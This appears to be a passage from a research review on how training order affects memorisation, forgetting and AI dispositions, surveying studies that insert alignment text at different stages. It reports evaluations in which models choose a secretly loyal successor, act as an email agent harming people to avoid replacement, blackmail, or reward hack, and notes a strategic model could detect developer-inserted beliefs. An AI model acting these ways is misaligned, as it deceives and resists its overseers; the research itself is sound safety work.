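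Inserting canaries requires control of the training run. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, found a way to measure memorisation in the released Pythia models, using a method from econometrics called difference-in-differences. They took text that the model trained on at step $g$ and compared its change in log-likelihood with that of held-out text:

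$$\hat\tau_{g,c} = \left(\bar Y_c(g) - \bar Y_{g-1}(g)\right) - \left(\bar Y_c(\infty) - \bar Y_{g-1}(\infty)\right)$$

Here $\bar Y_c(g)$ is the average log-likelihood at checkpoint $c$ of the text from step $g$, and $\infty$ marks the held-out text. If log-likelihood rises by 30 on the trained text and by 20 on the held-out text, memorisation is 10. Subtracting the held-out gain matters because a model gets better at predicting nearly all text during training.

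Text left a stronger immediate trace early in training, when the learning rate was high, but much of it was gone by step 95,000, the end of the first pass through the data. The models remembered the most recent text best. In the larger models some memory persisted and levelled off after about 25,000 steps, while the 70-million-parameter model kept none. The original Pythia team had found that a document's position in the training order made no difference to memorisation. Lesci and colleagues attributed the disagreement to different metrics and statistics.

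### How a model gains and loses a fact

Remembering a passage word for word is different from knowing what it says. Chang, Park and colleagues studied both in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024). They wrote passages about invented entities, such as a government of Mars, and added them to the training data while continuing to pretrain OLMo models. They then tested the models on the original sentences, on paraphrases, and on conclusions that required combining several sentences. Some passages appeared once, some ten times at intervals of 100 training steps, and some ten times in different wordings.

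Each appearance raised the probability of the right answer within a few steps, and the gain then shrank until the next appearance. To measure the shrinking, they divided the gain remaining after $t$ steps by the gain at its peak. This ratio, $R$, fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of time:

$$\Delta R \approx -a \log\frac{t_2}{t_1}$$

The model therefore loses as much between steps 100 and 200 as between steps 1,000 and 2,000. Chang and colleagues call this a power law, though the fitted equation is logarithmic. The constant $a$ was between 0.14 and 0.26 for a 7-billion-parameter model. It was higher for verbatim repeats than for paraphrases in most comparisons, and the initial advantage of verbatim repetition had mostly disappeared by 2,000 steps.

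A model builds up knowledge of a fact only if the fact reappears before the gain from its last appearance has faded; otherwise, it starts again from nothing each time. Chang and colleagues call the longest useful interval the "learnability threshold" and suggest that it explains why models know little about obscure subjects. They extrapolated the threshold by extending the fitted line to zero. When they cut the batch size from 2,048 sequences to 128, the model learned more from each appearance but forgot so much faster that the estimated threshold became dozens of times shorter.

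### Why the final checkpoint can look flat

The most exact test so far comes from the mid-training stage of OLMo 2 1B. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) reran this 50-billion-token stage with the same seed and data order as the Allen Institute's released run, but replaced 0.2% of the training sequences. They prepared 7,814 pairs of documents, matched on source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one document from each pair to insert. The released model, which had never seen the inserted documents, served as the comparison.

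A single appearance raised a document's average log-likelihood by 0.022 nats per token (the unit of the loss) compared with its partner. In the finished model, the gain hardly depended on when the document had appeared, which suggests that the model forgot nothing. Checkpoints saved every 1,000 steps gave a different picture:

| When the document appeared | Gain soon after | Share left at the end | Gain left at the end |
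|---|---|---|---|
| Before step 4,000 | 0.0843 | 21% | about 0.018 |
| After step 20,000 | 0.0217 | 82% | about 0.018 |

Early documents changed the model a lot, but later training overwrote most of that change. Late documents changed it little because the learning rate was falling to zero. The overwriting and the falling learning rate almost exactly offset each other, and the influence formula predicts this kind of trade-off. The shares are upper bounds because the first checkpoint after a document came about 495 steps later on average and missed the true peak.

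The learning-rate schedule also helps explain why this result is flat while Pythia shows a recency effect. Lesci and colleagues measured Pythia two-thirds of the way through a cosine schedule, when the learning rate was still at least a quarter of its peak, so recent text had not yet lost its advantage. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), a study of canaries in fine-tuning, used a constant learning rate and included each canary eight times. It reports a median exposure of 3.68 for canaries placed early, 8.74 in the middle and 13.29 late. Spacing the appearances 125 steps apart also gave higher exposure than spacing them 16 steps apart, even when the last appearances fell in the same window.

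Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, tested larger blocks of pretraining. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and inserted book passages, invented biographies and benchmark questions during only one half or one quarter of the run. Some were repeated up to 256 times. The final model had not memorised text inserted in the first quarter. Text inserted in the last quarter was easier to extract than the same text spread over the whole run. *Hubble* recommends putting sensitive data early, as Lesci and colleagues also suggest. Banaei and colleagues used a more sensitive measure and found that early text still leaves traces, so "forgotten" here means that the model no longer reproduces the text or answers questions about it.

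Such traces are rarely enough to identify a single document. With one threshold for all subjects and a false-alarm rate of 1%, Banaei and colleagues could detect only 3.8% of the inserted documents, even when they compared the model with its untouched copy. Thirteen matched pairs were enough to detect training on a collection of documents with 80% reliability. After post-training, 89% of the average effect remained.

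### Facts that disappear and come back

A model may still store a fact that it fails to recall. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) describes a small controlled experiment in which a transformer learned two sets of facts and then trained only on new ones. Recall of the old facts collapsed, recovered while the model was still training only on new facts, and then declined more slowly. The recovery must have come from knowledge that survived the collapse. According to the paper, fine-tuning first shifts the representations of all old facts together, which hides them, and normalisation (a rescaling step inside the network) undoes the shift once the model has learned the new facts. The paper attributes the slower decline to changes specific to each fact. When the answers to the new facts overlapped with both old sets, recall declined without the initial collapse.

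Whether a model retains a fact can depend more on what it learns afterwards than on how it learned the fact. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model learned one fact and then ten others. The model answered questions about the original fact correctly 8–9% of the time when the later facts were repeated statements, and 44–48% of the time when they were varied examples. The wording of the original fact made little difference. In some cases the model still assigned the original statement a higher probability than before training, although it could no longer answer a question about it.

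These experiments make it hard to state a simple law of forgetting. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), a position paper, lists predicting which sequences a model will memorise as an open problem and argues that repetition and recency alone aren't enough to predict it. The model's remaining capacity, its command of language and competing data probably matter too.

### A record of training order in the activations

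Forgetting experiments test whether a model retains what it learned. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) tested whether a model also holds information about when it learned something. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, an already trained model, in six successive stages on questions and answers about famous people. Each stage covered different people and made five passes through its data. They replaced every name with a random three-token alias so that the model couldn't use knowledge from pretraining to identify a person's stage.

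They then gave the model a new kind of question about each alias and recorded its activations, the numbers that its layers compute while it reads. They averaged the activations for each stage, which gave six points. The points lay in training order along a nearly straight line when projected onto a suitable plane. The lines from four independent runs, with different aliases and test questions, were roughly parallel.

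Part of this ordering follows from how they drew the plane, because its horizontal axis was the average difference between the first and last stages. But that choice does not determine where the four stages in between fall, and axes built from most other pairs of stages gave the same ordering. Only axes built from neighbouring early stages put some points out of order. The points follow a slight curve in the full activation space.

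To test whether single aliases carry the signal, they trained linear probes, simple classifiers that separate two groups of activations with a flat boundary. A probe distinguished first-stage aliases from last-stage ones with over 90% accuracy on aliases it had not been trained on. Neighbouring stages were harder to separate, especially early ones. Accuracy was 50%, as expected, in several controls, including a model trained on all six datasets mixed together from the start, a model with no fine-tuning, and a probe with shuffled labels. The effect also appeared in Qwen2.5 models, in an 8-billion-parameter Llama with a lighter form of fine-tuning, and after single passes through data with no repeated examples.

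The probe might have been detecting something simpler, such as larger activations or greater confidence for recent material. To test this, Krasheninnikov and colleagues balanced the two groups on six statistics of the activations and, separately, on seven statistics of the model's output probabilities. They sorted the examples into bins by all the statistics at once and kept equal numbers from each group in every bin. At eight of the ten token positions tested, accuracy fell no more than it did when examples were removed at random. Balancing on measures from sampled continuations lowered accuracy by several percentage points at most positions, but most of the signal remained unexplained.

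Recency only partly explains a stage's position on the line. Training again on an earlier stage's data moved that stage to the recent end, but tripling the number of passes in a stage also pushed it further in that direction. After 30 more passes on all six datasets mixed together, the model had seen every dataset equally recently, yet the original order was still visible and the probe scored about 63%.

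The model can use this information when trained to. A model trained in two stages was fine-tuned further to identify which stage an alias came from. It then answered correctly for 79.8% of aliases left out of that further fine-tuning, against 50% for guessing. Krasheninnikov and colleagues do not claim that models use the signal in ordinary use, but they raise the possibility that a strategic model could use it to identify which beliefs its developers had recently inserted.

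### What the same test would need in pretraining

All of these results come from fine-tuning, with clean boundaries between stages, several passes and invented names that occurred in only one stage. Pretraining has none of these properties. A well-known person appears throughout a shuffled corpus, so no single training date is associated with them. Text that does arrive in one stage usually has a distinctive form, so a probe that separates web pages from synthetic mathematics problems may only be detecting genre.

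The lines are parallel, so the direction may have existed in the pretrained model before the experiments. Krasheninnikov and colleagues consider whether models might learn to track recency because related documents appear close together in training, which would make recent topics useful to remember. They find this less plausible because it requires a non-random order in pretraining. Shuffling within a stage removes these clusters, and there are probably too few changes between stages to teach a model much. A direction that separates familiar names from unfamiliar ones would be useful under any order, and they found that such a direction also sorts the six stages correctly.

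A convincing pretraining test would insert invented entities at random points in a run, several per time window, and train a probe on some of them to date the others. It would also vary how often each entity appears, so that weak memories could not be mistaken for old ones. The run by Banaei and colleagues has part of this design. Its inserted documents have known positions, and their final gains in likelihood hardly depend on position, so a probe that could date them would have to use a signal other than likelihood. But a single appearance leaves so small a trace that a probe's failure would prove little.

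### Early training that leaves a lasting mark

Several lines of work suggest that early data can have lasting effects, so the order of training data can matter. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (2019), Achille, Rovere and Soatto trained image classifiers first on blurred pictures and then on sharp ones. If the blur lasted too long, no amount of later training on sharp pictures let the network catch up, and its error could roughly triple. Turning the pictures upside down or scrambling the labels for the same period did no lasting harm. The damage came from depriving the network of fine detail while its basic visual features were forming.

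Language pretraining on shuffled text is unlikely to cause such deprivation, since every kind of text is present from the start, though a strict curriculum might. Loopie still learned to program even though it got its dedicated code only in its second stage, so at least programming has no early cutoff as strict as the one for blurred images.

A related worry is that long training reduces a model's ability to learn. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, trained a network on thousands of image classification tasks in sequence. Its accuracy on new tasks fell from 89% early on to 77% by the two-thousandth, about what a linear model achieves. In language models, Chang and colleagues found that OLMo learned new facts about equally well after 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, and this held when they used the same learning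 rate for all three. But Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that after instruction tuning, an OLMo-1B checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2% worse on several benchmarks than one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. They attribute this to parameters becoming more sensitive to any change. Longer pretraining may thus leave a model able to learn new facts but make its existing abilities easier to damage.

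Early data can also shape how a model stores what it learns later. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that mixing a small fraction of the post-training data into pretraining helped models keep the post-trained ability through a further round of fine-tuning. The paper explains this with a two-layer linear model, in which early exposure changes the features the ability relies on. *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026) compared abstract training data placed before, during and after ordinary language pretraining. The benefit was largest when the abstract data came first and smaller when it came midway. Abstract data placed afterwards gave no average gain on question answering, even with the best learning rate tested. The abstract phases used their own optimizer while the language schedule paused, so the falling learning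 rate that confounds many timing experiments can't easily explain the difference. Adding more abstract phases later had mixed effects.

The claim closest to the safety debate is that post-trained models tend to return to their pretrained behaviour, which *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang et al., 2024) calls elasticity. The paper treats training as data compression and derives that further fine-tuning reduces performance on each earlier dataset by an amount inversely related to the dataset's size. Alignment data is tiny beside the pretraining corpus, so performance on it should fall far more. In the paper's experiments, models trained on a larger number of desirable responses lost that behaviour faster at first when they were then trained on undesirable ones. The effect grew with model size and with the amount of pretraining.

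The analogy with a spring is contestable, because the derivation assumes an idealised compressor. A larger problem for the question of order is that pretraining data both comes first and is thousands of times larger than the data that follows, and these experiments don't separate the effects of order and size. The theory attributes the result to size, so it would predict the same result if a small dataset had come first and the large one second.

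### Recovery before the repeat arrives

In *Reawakening Knowledge*, Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned language models on a short list of documents in a fixed, repeating cycle, whereas most studies of forgetting assume that old material never returns or returns at random. The models took several gradient steps on each document. The loss on the first document rose while the model trained on the others, but after a few cycles it began to fall again before that document came back. The paper calls this anticipatory recovery. It was stronger in larger networks and did not occur when the same documents came in random order.

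This differs from the spurious forgetting described earlier, where recovery came without any repetition. Here a regular sequence leaves its structure in the parameters, which an account where each document's influence simply fades would not predict. Forgetting measured halfway through a cycle can therefore overstate what the model will have lost when the material returns.

Pretraining rarely repeats documents in a fixed cycle. In a single shuffled pass, no sequence repeats. Developers who repeat a corpus, as Loopie's did four times, would create a cycle only if they kept the same order. That cycle would be hundreds of billions of tokens long instead of a few dozen documents, and it is unknown whether recovery would still occur at that length. The result is more relevant to agents or assistants that keep learning from a stream of experience, where days and tasks do recur in order. They may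 need shuffling less than experience with small networks suggests.

### Which content follows recency and which follows exposure

Recency matters most for single passages and for facts that appear only a few times in training. Several teams found this independently by inserting text at random positions, so the evidence is good, though a learning rate that falls to zero can cancel the advantage of late data. When a fact recurs often, total exposure matters more. In the OLMo 2 experiment, 32 appearances of a paper had about 31 times the effect of one. Wei and colleagues found that the same number of copies left a weaker memory in a corpus five times larger, so the count matters relative to the size of the corpus, and the gaps between appearances matter too.

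The evidence on skills is more mixed. Models forget part of one skill when they fine-tune on another, but ordinary text involves grammar, inference and simple arithmetic in almost every batch, so models practise these skills constantly. This may be why models trained on different shuffles acquire skills in a similar order. A specialised skill that depends on a rare kind of text should behave more like a fact, and models should retain it better if that text comes late or is repeated.

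General tendencies appear to follow total exposure, though few experiments have tested this directly. In the run by Banaei and colleagues, the model's log-likelihood on scientific papers it never saw rose by 0.042 nats per token because it had read similar papers, which made up about 0.12% of the stage. That was nearly twice the extra gain from seeing a particular paper once. Shifts towards a kind of text therefore build up across documents, while the details of each document fade. It is less certain that the same holds for dispositions such as honesty or refusal, because elasticity experiments don't separate the effect of training earlier from the effect of training on more data, and likelihood on scientific papers is weak evidence of how a model behaves when it has a choice.

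## Experiments on when alignment and safety data is introduced

The argument about path dependence rests on whether early data can shape a model's dispositions in ways that later training doesn't undo, which the elasticity experiments didn't settle. Several teams have since varied when a model is first trained on text about how an AI should behave. Most of them also changed the amount of that text, so interpreting their results requires comparing token counts as much as timing.

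### Measuring a disposition in a base model

A base model has no settled character that researchers can ask about, since it continues whatever text it receives, whether a safety manual or a story about a treacherous robot. Researchers therefore put the model in the role of an AI, describe a situation, and check which continuation it assigns a higher probability.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 to write 4,174 questions of this kind, based on articles, podcasts and a textbook about AI safety. In one, the model has to design the training of its own successor. It can make the successor genuinely adopt the goals in the developers' specification, although the model's own preferences may then be lost, or it can make the successor loyal to the model's values while appearing to evaluators to follow the specification. The prompt describes the model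 as an AI, labels the options A and B, and ends where the answer letter should go. The misalignment rate is the share of questions on which the model picks the misaligned option, here the secretly loyal successor.

Small models often favour whichever option comes first, so the team asked each question in eight versions, using four layouts, each with the options in both orders. The team also gave the questions to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which chose the misaligned option less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. A capable model can therefore tell the options apart, and its answers depend on the character it takes on.

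A small model's rate is harder to interpret. Guessing gives 50%, so a rate of 45% could mean that the model has no preference, or that it has firm preferences in opposite directions on different questions. Picking a letter also has no consequences for the model, which makes it very different from accepting a shutdown that the model has the tools to prevent.

### Text about AI behaviour at three points in training

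Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of mid-training data. They had other language models write about 15 million synthetic documents, totaling about 11 billion tokens, in the style of research papers, news reports, textbook chapters and science fiction. In each document, an AI faces a scenario from one of the 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts. The AI acts well in about half of the documents and badly in the rest. The 1,503 questions from the textbook had no matching documents, so the researchers could use them to test whether any effect spread to new scenarios.

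Each model received one kind of document at one of three times:

- throughout training, with 5 billion tokens in pretraining and 0.5 billion in mid-training, or about 1% of each stage;
- in mid-training only, with 0.5 billion tokens spread over the whole stage;
- at the very end, in an extra billion tokens after mid-training, half of them synthetic documents and half replay.

The table gives misalignment rates on the questions that had matching documents. The last column shows the post-trained model's rate when the prompt included an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

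| Synthetic documents | Tokens of them | Base model | After post-training | With the added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| AI acts well, throughout | 5.5B | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| AI acts well, mid-training only | 0.5B | 6.0% | 24.2% | 13.8% |
| AI acts well, at the very end | 0.5B | 0.9% | 15.2% | 9.4% |
| AI acts badly, throughout | 5.5B | 50.8% | 26.9% | 20.9% |
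| AI acts badly, mid-training only | 0.5B | 67.2% | 44.6% | 42.3% |
| AI acts badly, at the very end | 0.5B | 73.5% | 45.7% | 42.6% |

Documents about well-behaved AIs, mixed in throughout, cut the base model's rate from 45% to 9%. On the textbook questions the rate fell from 40% to 6%, so the model had learned more than the answers to particular scenarios. In another run, the team used a keyword filter to remove text about AI from both stages and repeated some of the remaining documents to make up the missing tokens. That lowered the rate only to 31%.

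Among base models, documents introduced later moved the rate further, in both directions. This recency effect is more convincing because the late models saw only an eleventh as much synthetic text as the models that had it throughout. The final stage was also very short, at 1 billion of about 551 billion tokens. That is roughly 0.2% of base-model training, though Tice and colleagues describe it as the last 1%.

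Post-training consisted of about 4 billion tokens of conversations, followed by training on pairs of better and worse answers. Afterward, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs throughout was at 13.2%, and the one trained on them at the very end was at 15.2%. With the added instruction, they were level. The late models lost much more of their gain during post-training, which raised the rate by 18 points for the mid-training model and 14 for the model with documents at the end, compared with 4 for the model with documents throughout. This could mean that dispositions learned early last longer, but it could equally mean that 5.5 billion tokens have a more lasting effect than half a billion, and the design cannot separate the two explanations.

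The two late models can be compared at equal dose. Both trained on the same half billion tokens while the learning rate followed a cosine curve from the same peak to zero, so their exposure was equal by the crude measure of summed learning rate. After post-training, the model given the documents at the very end did better than the mid-training model by 9 points without the added instruction and by about 4 with it, but in a parallel set of models trained on the filtered text, the gaps were about 8 points and zero. The concentration of documents also differed, at half of each batch in the final stage and 1% in mid-training.

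Tice and colleagues trained one model per condition. Their standard errors, mostly between 1 and 2 points, measure variation across the eight versions of each question, not variation between pretraining runs. Measures of bias varied considerably between seeds in the Pythia models. The seed is very unlikely to explain a fall from 45% to 9%, but it could easily explain a gap between 13.2% and 15.2%.

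When documents about badly behaved AIs came late in training, the post-trained model was more misaligned than the model that had none, but when they came throughout, it was less misaligned, at 26.9% against 34.9%. Tice and colleagues suggest an explanation from *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Kenneth Li, Yida Chen and colleagues, 2025), which proposes that undesirable text in pretraining can make the undesirable behaviour easier to correct afterwards. A clear internal representation of bad conduct would give post-training something definite to suppress. On this account, the same kind of text could help or harm depending on when it arrives. But the amount of this text also differed elevenfold between the two runs. In the run that had it throughout, the misalignment rate dropped sharply in the first 2,000 steps of mid-training, although the share of these documents had not changed, and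 the team could not explain why.

After a further 728 million tokens of training on multiple-choice questions and Python exercises, the models showed these dispositions at about the same rates as at the end of post-training, with no drift back towards their pretrained behaviour. However, training on a narrow set of harmful answers, such as bad medical advice, made models broadly misaligned, an effect known as emergent misalignment. This happened whether or not text about well-behaved AIs had been included throughout pretraining.

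### Safety data from four starting points

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, by Tomek Korbak and colleagues (2023), is the earliest comparison of using alignment data during pretraining with using it afterwards. They pretrained models on text together with a signal of how well that text matched human preferences. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, report that these models, with about 100 million parameters, were less toxic than models that had ordinary pretraining and then fine-tuning. Fine-tuning usually covers far fewer tokens than pretraining, so a comparison like this tends to change the amount of alignment data as well as when it is introduced.

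Sam and colleagues tested when during pretraining such data should begin. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens and introduced safety data from the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. Until safety data was introduced, a model read only text that a classifier had judged safe. Afterward, it also read material made from harmful web pages. The team rewrote some pages to keep the facts and explain the danger, and turned the most harmful ones into conversations in which an assistant declines a request and gives its reasons. In one version of the experiment, they also inserted warning markers throughout harmful text, so that the model learned to predict a marker wherever the text turned dangerous.

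The marker allows a safer way of generating answers, called SafeBeam. The model develops ten continuations at once, and the software repeatedly discards the half where the model gives the warning marker the highest probability of coming next. Sam and colleagues compared SafeBeam with ordinary sampling, which draws each token from the ten most probable. They measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model complies with. The table shows which starting point gave the lowest rate.

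| Stage of testing | Ordinary sampling | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | After 20% or 60% | From the start |
| After instruction tuning | After 20% or 60% | From the start |
| After further fine-tuning on school mathematics | After about 20% | From the start |
| Against attack text optimised for each model | Little difference | After 20% or 60% |

There is no single best point to start adding safety data. The differences between starting points were clearest after fine-tuning on mathematics. That data contained nothing harmful, but such training often erodes a model's refusals. Among base models under ordinary sampling, the one that never received safety data was the least safe, even though it was trained on no text judged harmful. This fits Kenneth Li and colleagues' view that a model needs some exposure to bad material in order to avoid producing it.

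Earlier starts also gave the models a clearer internal distinction between safe and harmful text. Linear probes trained on each model's last-layer activations separated the two best when the safety data, with markers, was included from the beginning. That would explain why SafeBeam usually does best with an early start, since it depends on the model's estimate of when the marker should appear. A clear internal distinction did not by itself produce the safest answers under ordinary sampling, so a probe result is a poor substitute for testing behaviour.

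Sam and colleagues hypothesize that a model may integrate safety data more deeply once it has learned general language and facts, and that data introduced too early may teach only shallow rules. The experiment's design also allows other explanations. If the safety data's share of the mixture stayed the same once introduced, the model that started at 0% saw two and a half times as much of it as the model that started at 60%. The team acknowledges this confound but argues that the amount cannot be the whole explanation, because safety did not rise steadily with the number of safety tokens. This rules out a steady benefit from more safety data, but an intermediate amount of refusals and warnings could still be best regardless of when the model saw it, which would produce much the same results. To separate the two explanations, the team would have needed to give every model the same safety tokens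 and vary only when they appeared in training.

The reported spread comes from five seeds, apparently for sampling answers, since the team averaged its safety results over five samples, so it leaves out variation between pretraining runs. Average accuracy on seven capability benchmarks ranged from 35.6% to 37.2% across the four models and was highest for the model that received safety data earliest, so early safety data did not visibly reduce capability.

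### The same text at the start or at the end

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) came much closer to changing only the timing in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. They wrote a constitution, a document of principles for an AI assistant, and had another model use it to write first-person reflections on about 51 million pretraining documents, half harmful and half ordinary. The reflections averaged 53 tokens, and each appeared at a random point in its document, after a marker showing that a new speaker had begun. They added about 2.7 billion tokens, or 0.55% of the training mixture.

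One model was trained on the reflections throughout pretraining, within the documents they annotated. A second model had ordinary pretraining and was trained on the reflections only in the final stage. In that stage, the team included the annotated documents again so that the reflections appeared in the same contexts, but computed the loss only on the reflections. The two models therefore learned from exactly the same set of tokens. A third model received the reflections at both times, and others received none. All of the models then had the same post-training, on conversations that the team had rewritten in the voice of the reflections.

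The results depended on the disposition. AIRiskDilemmas is a set of two-option moral problems unlike anything in the training data. In one, an AI finds fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must either report them or hide them to keep the drug available. The early model chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the late model, which did no better than a model without any reflections. The early model also led by about 14 points on the harder questions about the constitution. It ranked truthfulness and justice as its top values, while the late model ranked learning and creativity highest.

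The late reflections improved resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with harmful requests, at least as well as the early ones. Minder and colleagues suspect that recent exposure strengthens the refusals that post-training then teaches. In a later test, they fine-tuned every model on 60,000 chemistry examples. The success rate of one set of attacks rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and starting the reflections early gave no clear protection. Adding 3,000 safety examples to the same training brought the rate back to about 2% for every model. The early model still led on values after the chemistry training, though all the models got worse.

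Refusals thus faded without repeated training, like the facts in the forgetting experiments, while early training still had some effect on broader values. This is the best evidence so far that data order can affect dispositions, but three features of the comparison favoured the early model.

The late reflections came during the cooldown at the end of pretraining, when the learning rate was falling. The same number of tokens therefore had less influence on the parameters, just as mathematics data has less effect late in a cosine schedule. The late model also learned from its reflections without learning from the surrounding documents at the same time. In a smaller trial with reflections from the start, removing the loss on harmful documents while keeping it on the reflections nearly eliminated the benefit on the constitution test. The late model had trained on those documents earlier, so the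 cases differ, but some of its disadvantage may come from this arrangement rather than the timing. The early model's lead on moral dilemmas appeared only when the post-training conversations matched the reflections, and it disappeared with the original answers from the same datasets. Early data seems to have given the model a character that matching post-training data could bring out but ordinary post-training data did not.

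Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their findings hold for one configuration of data, optimizer and seed, though they ran the comparison at two scales. The early model's lead on the dilemmas was about 4 points with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, and 19 points with 3 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens. If that trend is real, small experiments understate the value of an early start, but two scales are weak evidence of a trend.

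The case for a recency effect in base models is strong, because Tice and colleagues got larger shifts from far less text when it came late in training. It is much less certain how much of a late shift remains after post-training. The evidence that an early start helps instill lasting values comes mainly from one carefully matched pair of models at each of two sizes, and the late-start models probably had a lower learning rate. As far as anyone can tell from models this small, i.i.d. shuffling of alignment text through the whole run is therefore a reasonable choice for values but unnecessary for refusals.

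### Alignment text just before fine-tuning

Developers who cannot afford to repeat pretraining can introduce alignment data only afterwards. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic and its fellows programme, describes a stage between pretraining and alignment fine-tuning. In this stage, the model is trained on synthetic documents that discuss its Model Spec, the document in which the developer explains how the model should behave and why.

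A toy experiment shows the purpose of the stage. The team trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents that explained a preference for some cheeses over others, such as cream cheese over Brie, by a liking for affordable things. They trained a second copy on documents that explained the same preferences by a liking for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations in which the assistant expressed these cheese preferences. The first copy went on to prefer affordable art and transport, and the second took more pro-American political positions. The fine-tuning data was consistent with either motive, and the earlier documents determined which one each copy adopted, which is a mild and useful form of path dependence.

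Li and colleagues then tested models in the role of a company's email agent that discovers it may be replaced and can do harm to prevent it. With the documents and the fine-tuning together, the rate of harmful actions fell from 68% to 5% for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and from 54% to 7% for a Qwen3 model of the same size. Fine-tuning on worked reasoning about the Spec, without the documents, left the rates at 48% and 14%. These rates are averages over four training seeds, more than is usual in pretraining experiments. With enough fine-tuning data, the Qwen3 model trained on reasoning alone caught up, so the documents may mainly reduce the amount of fine-tuning data needed. The comparisons tested the document stage only at its usual position, so they don't show whether the same documents would do more if they came earlier.

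Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) replicated the basic effect in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* with larger models, up to 110 billion parameters, and more documents, up to a billion tokens. They invented a world in which an AI assigns ships' crews to trading runs. One set of documents describes dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, and another describes dispatchers who choose the cheapest crew. The models then trained on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later led to different choices, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time if it had trained on the charter documents, and chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time if it had trained on the documents about saving money.

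The effect was also easy to undo. Replacing 2% of the fine-tuning examples (164) with ones that favoured the cheapest crew cut the charter model's rate from 90% to 13%. At most about 80,000 tokens of later training outweighed 190 million tokens of earlier documents, more than 2,000 times as many. Recency is only part of the reason, because the later examples also shared the test's task and format. In conversation, the altered model could still recall the charter and endorsed it about as often as before, so asking about its values would not have revealed the change.

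The fine-tuning examples involved only five of the charter's seven clauses. For the other two, training on the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter one. The gains shrank when the documents described those clauses without showing anyone applying them. Baines and colleagues also replaced supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning in a different model. Without a reasoning phase before its answers, the model trained on the charter followed it only 8 points more often than a control, compared with 34 points after supervised fine-tuning. Most of these conditions had a single seed.

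Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a similar gap between what models say and what they do. They added documents to mid-training that presented reward hacking, meaning exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, as acceptable behaviour. They hoped this would keep models that later learned to reward hack from becoming bad in general. The models did describe reward hacking favourably, but they still became broadly misaligned after reinforcement learning taught them to do it. Reframing the behaviour as acceptable during reinforcement learning prevented this. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents steer later training predictably when they create new associations but unpredictably when they have to override old ones. The models had already learned to associate reward hacking with bad character. They had no earlier associations with the fictional charter, so its success may exaggerate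 how well late documents can counter real vices.

### Why the results don't yet reach frontier models

The models trained on alignment text from the first token had at most 6.9 billion parameters and saw about 550 billion tokens in total, while DeepSeek-V4 trained on more than 32 trillion. Nobody knows how the amount of alignment text should grow with the length of the run. If it needs to be a fixed share of the mixture, the 1% that Tice and colleagues used would come to more than 300 billion synthetic tokens in a run as long as DeepSeek-V4's. If a fixed number of tokens is enough, half a billion would do, or less than 0.002% of that run. Models memorise a repeated passage less strongly when the corpus is larger, which suggests that the share matters, but dispositions may scale differently from memorised text.

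Results from small models may not hold for larger ones. Baines and colleagues left a 4-billion-parameter model out of their main comparisons because the documents had no effect on its behaviour at any dose they tried, from 1 million to 50 million tokens, though the same recipe worked on larger models. Minder and colleagues saw the early model's lead on moral dilemmas more than quadruple between their two scales. Extrapolating from 3 billion parameters to several hundred billion means assuming that neither kind of change happens again.

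Post-training differs even more. Tice and colleagues, Sam and colleagues, and Minder and colleagues all used short post-training without reinforcement learning, whereas laboratories now spend comparable amounts of computing time on reinforcement learning and pretraining. Evidence conflicts on whether the effects of alignment text survive such training. According to Baines and colleagues, an OpenAI team led by Tomek Korbak found in March 2026 that the effects of alignment mid-training tend to disappear during post-training on reasoning, and that it brought no clear improvement on realistic conversations and agent tasks.

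Anthropic reports the opposite for Claude. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on fictional stories about admirable AIs, and the models' rate of blackmail in a staged dilemma fell from 65% to 19%. They say the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning. The disagreement may come from the documents, the reinforcement learning or how demanding the tests were, and outsiders can't examine either company's training data to find out.

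Kutasov and colleagues also offer evidence that what a frontier model learned in pretraining can still affect its behavior after safety training. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. They think the model then drew on its expectations of AIs in general, many of them probably from science fiction, because safety training had shaped the Claude character and left those expectations largely unchanged. This fits Minder and colleagues' view that post-training selects among characters the model already learned in pretraining. It does not show that the science fiction mattered because it came before safety training, since the amount of it could also explain the effect.

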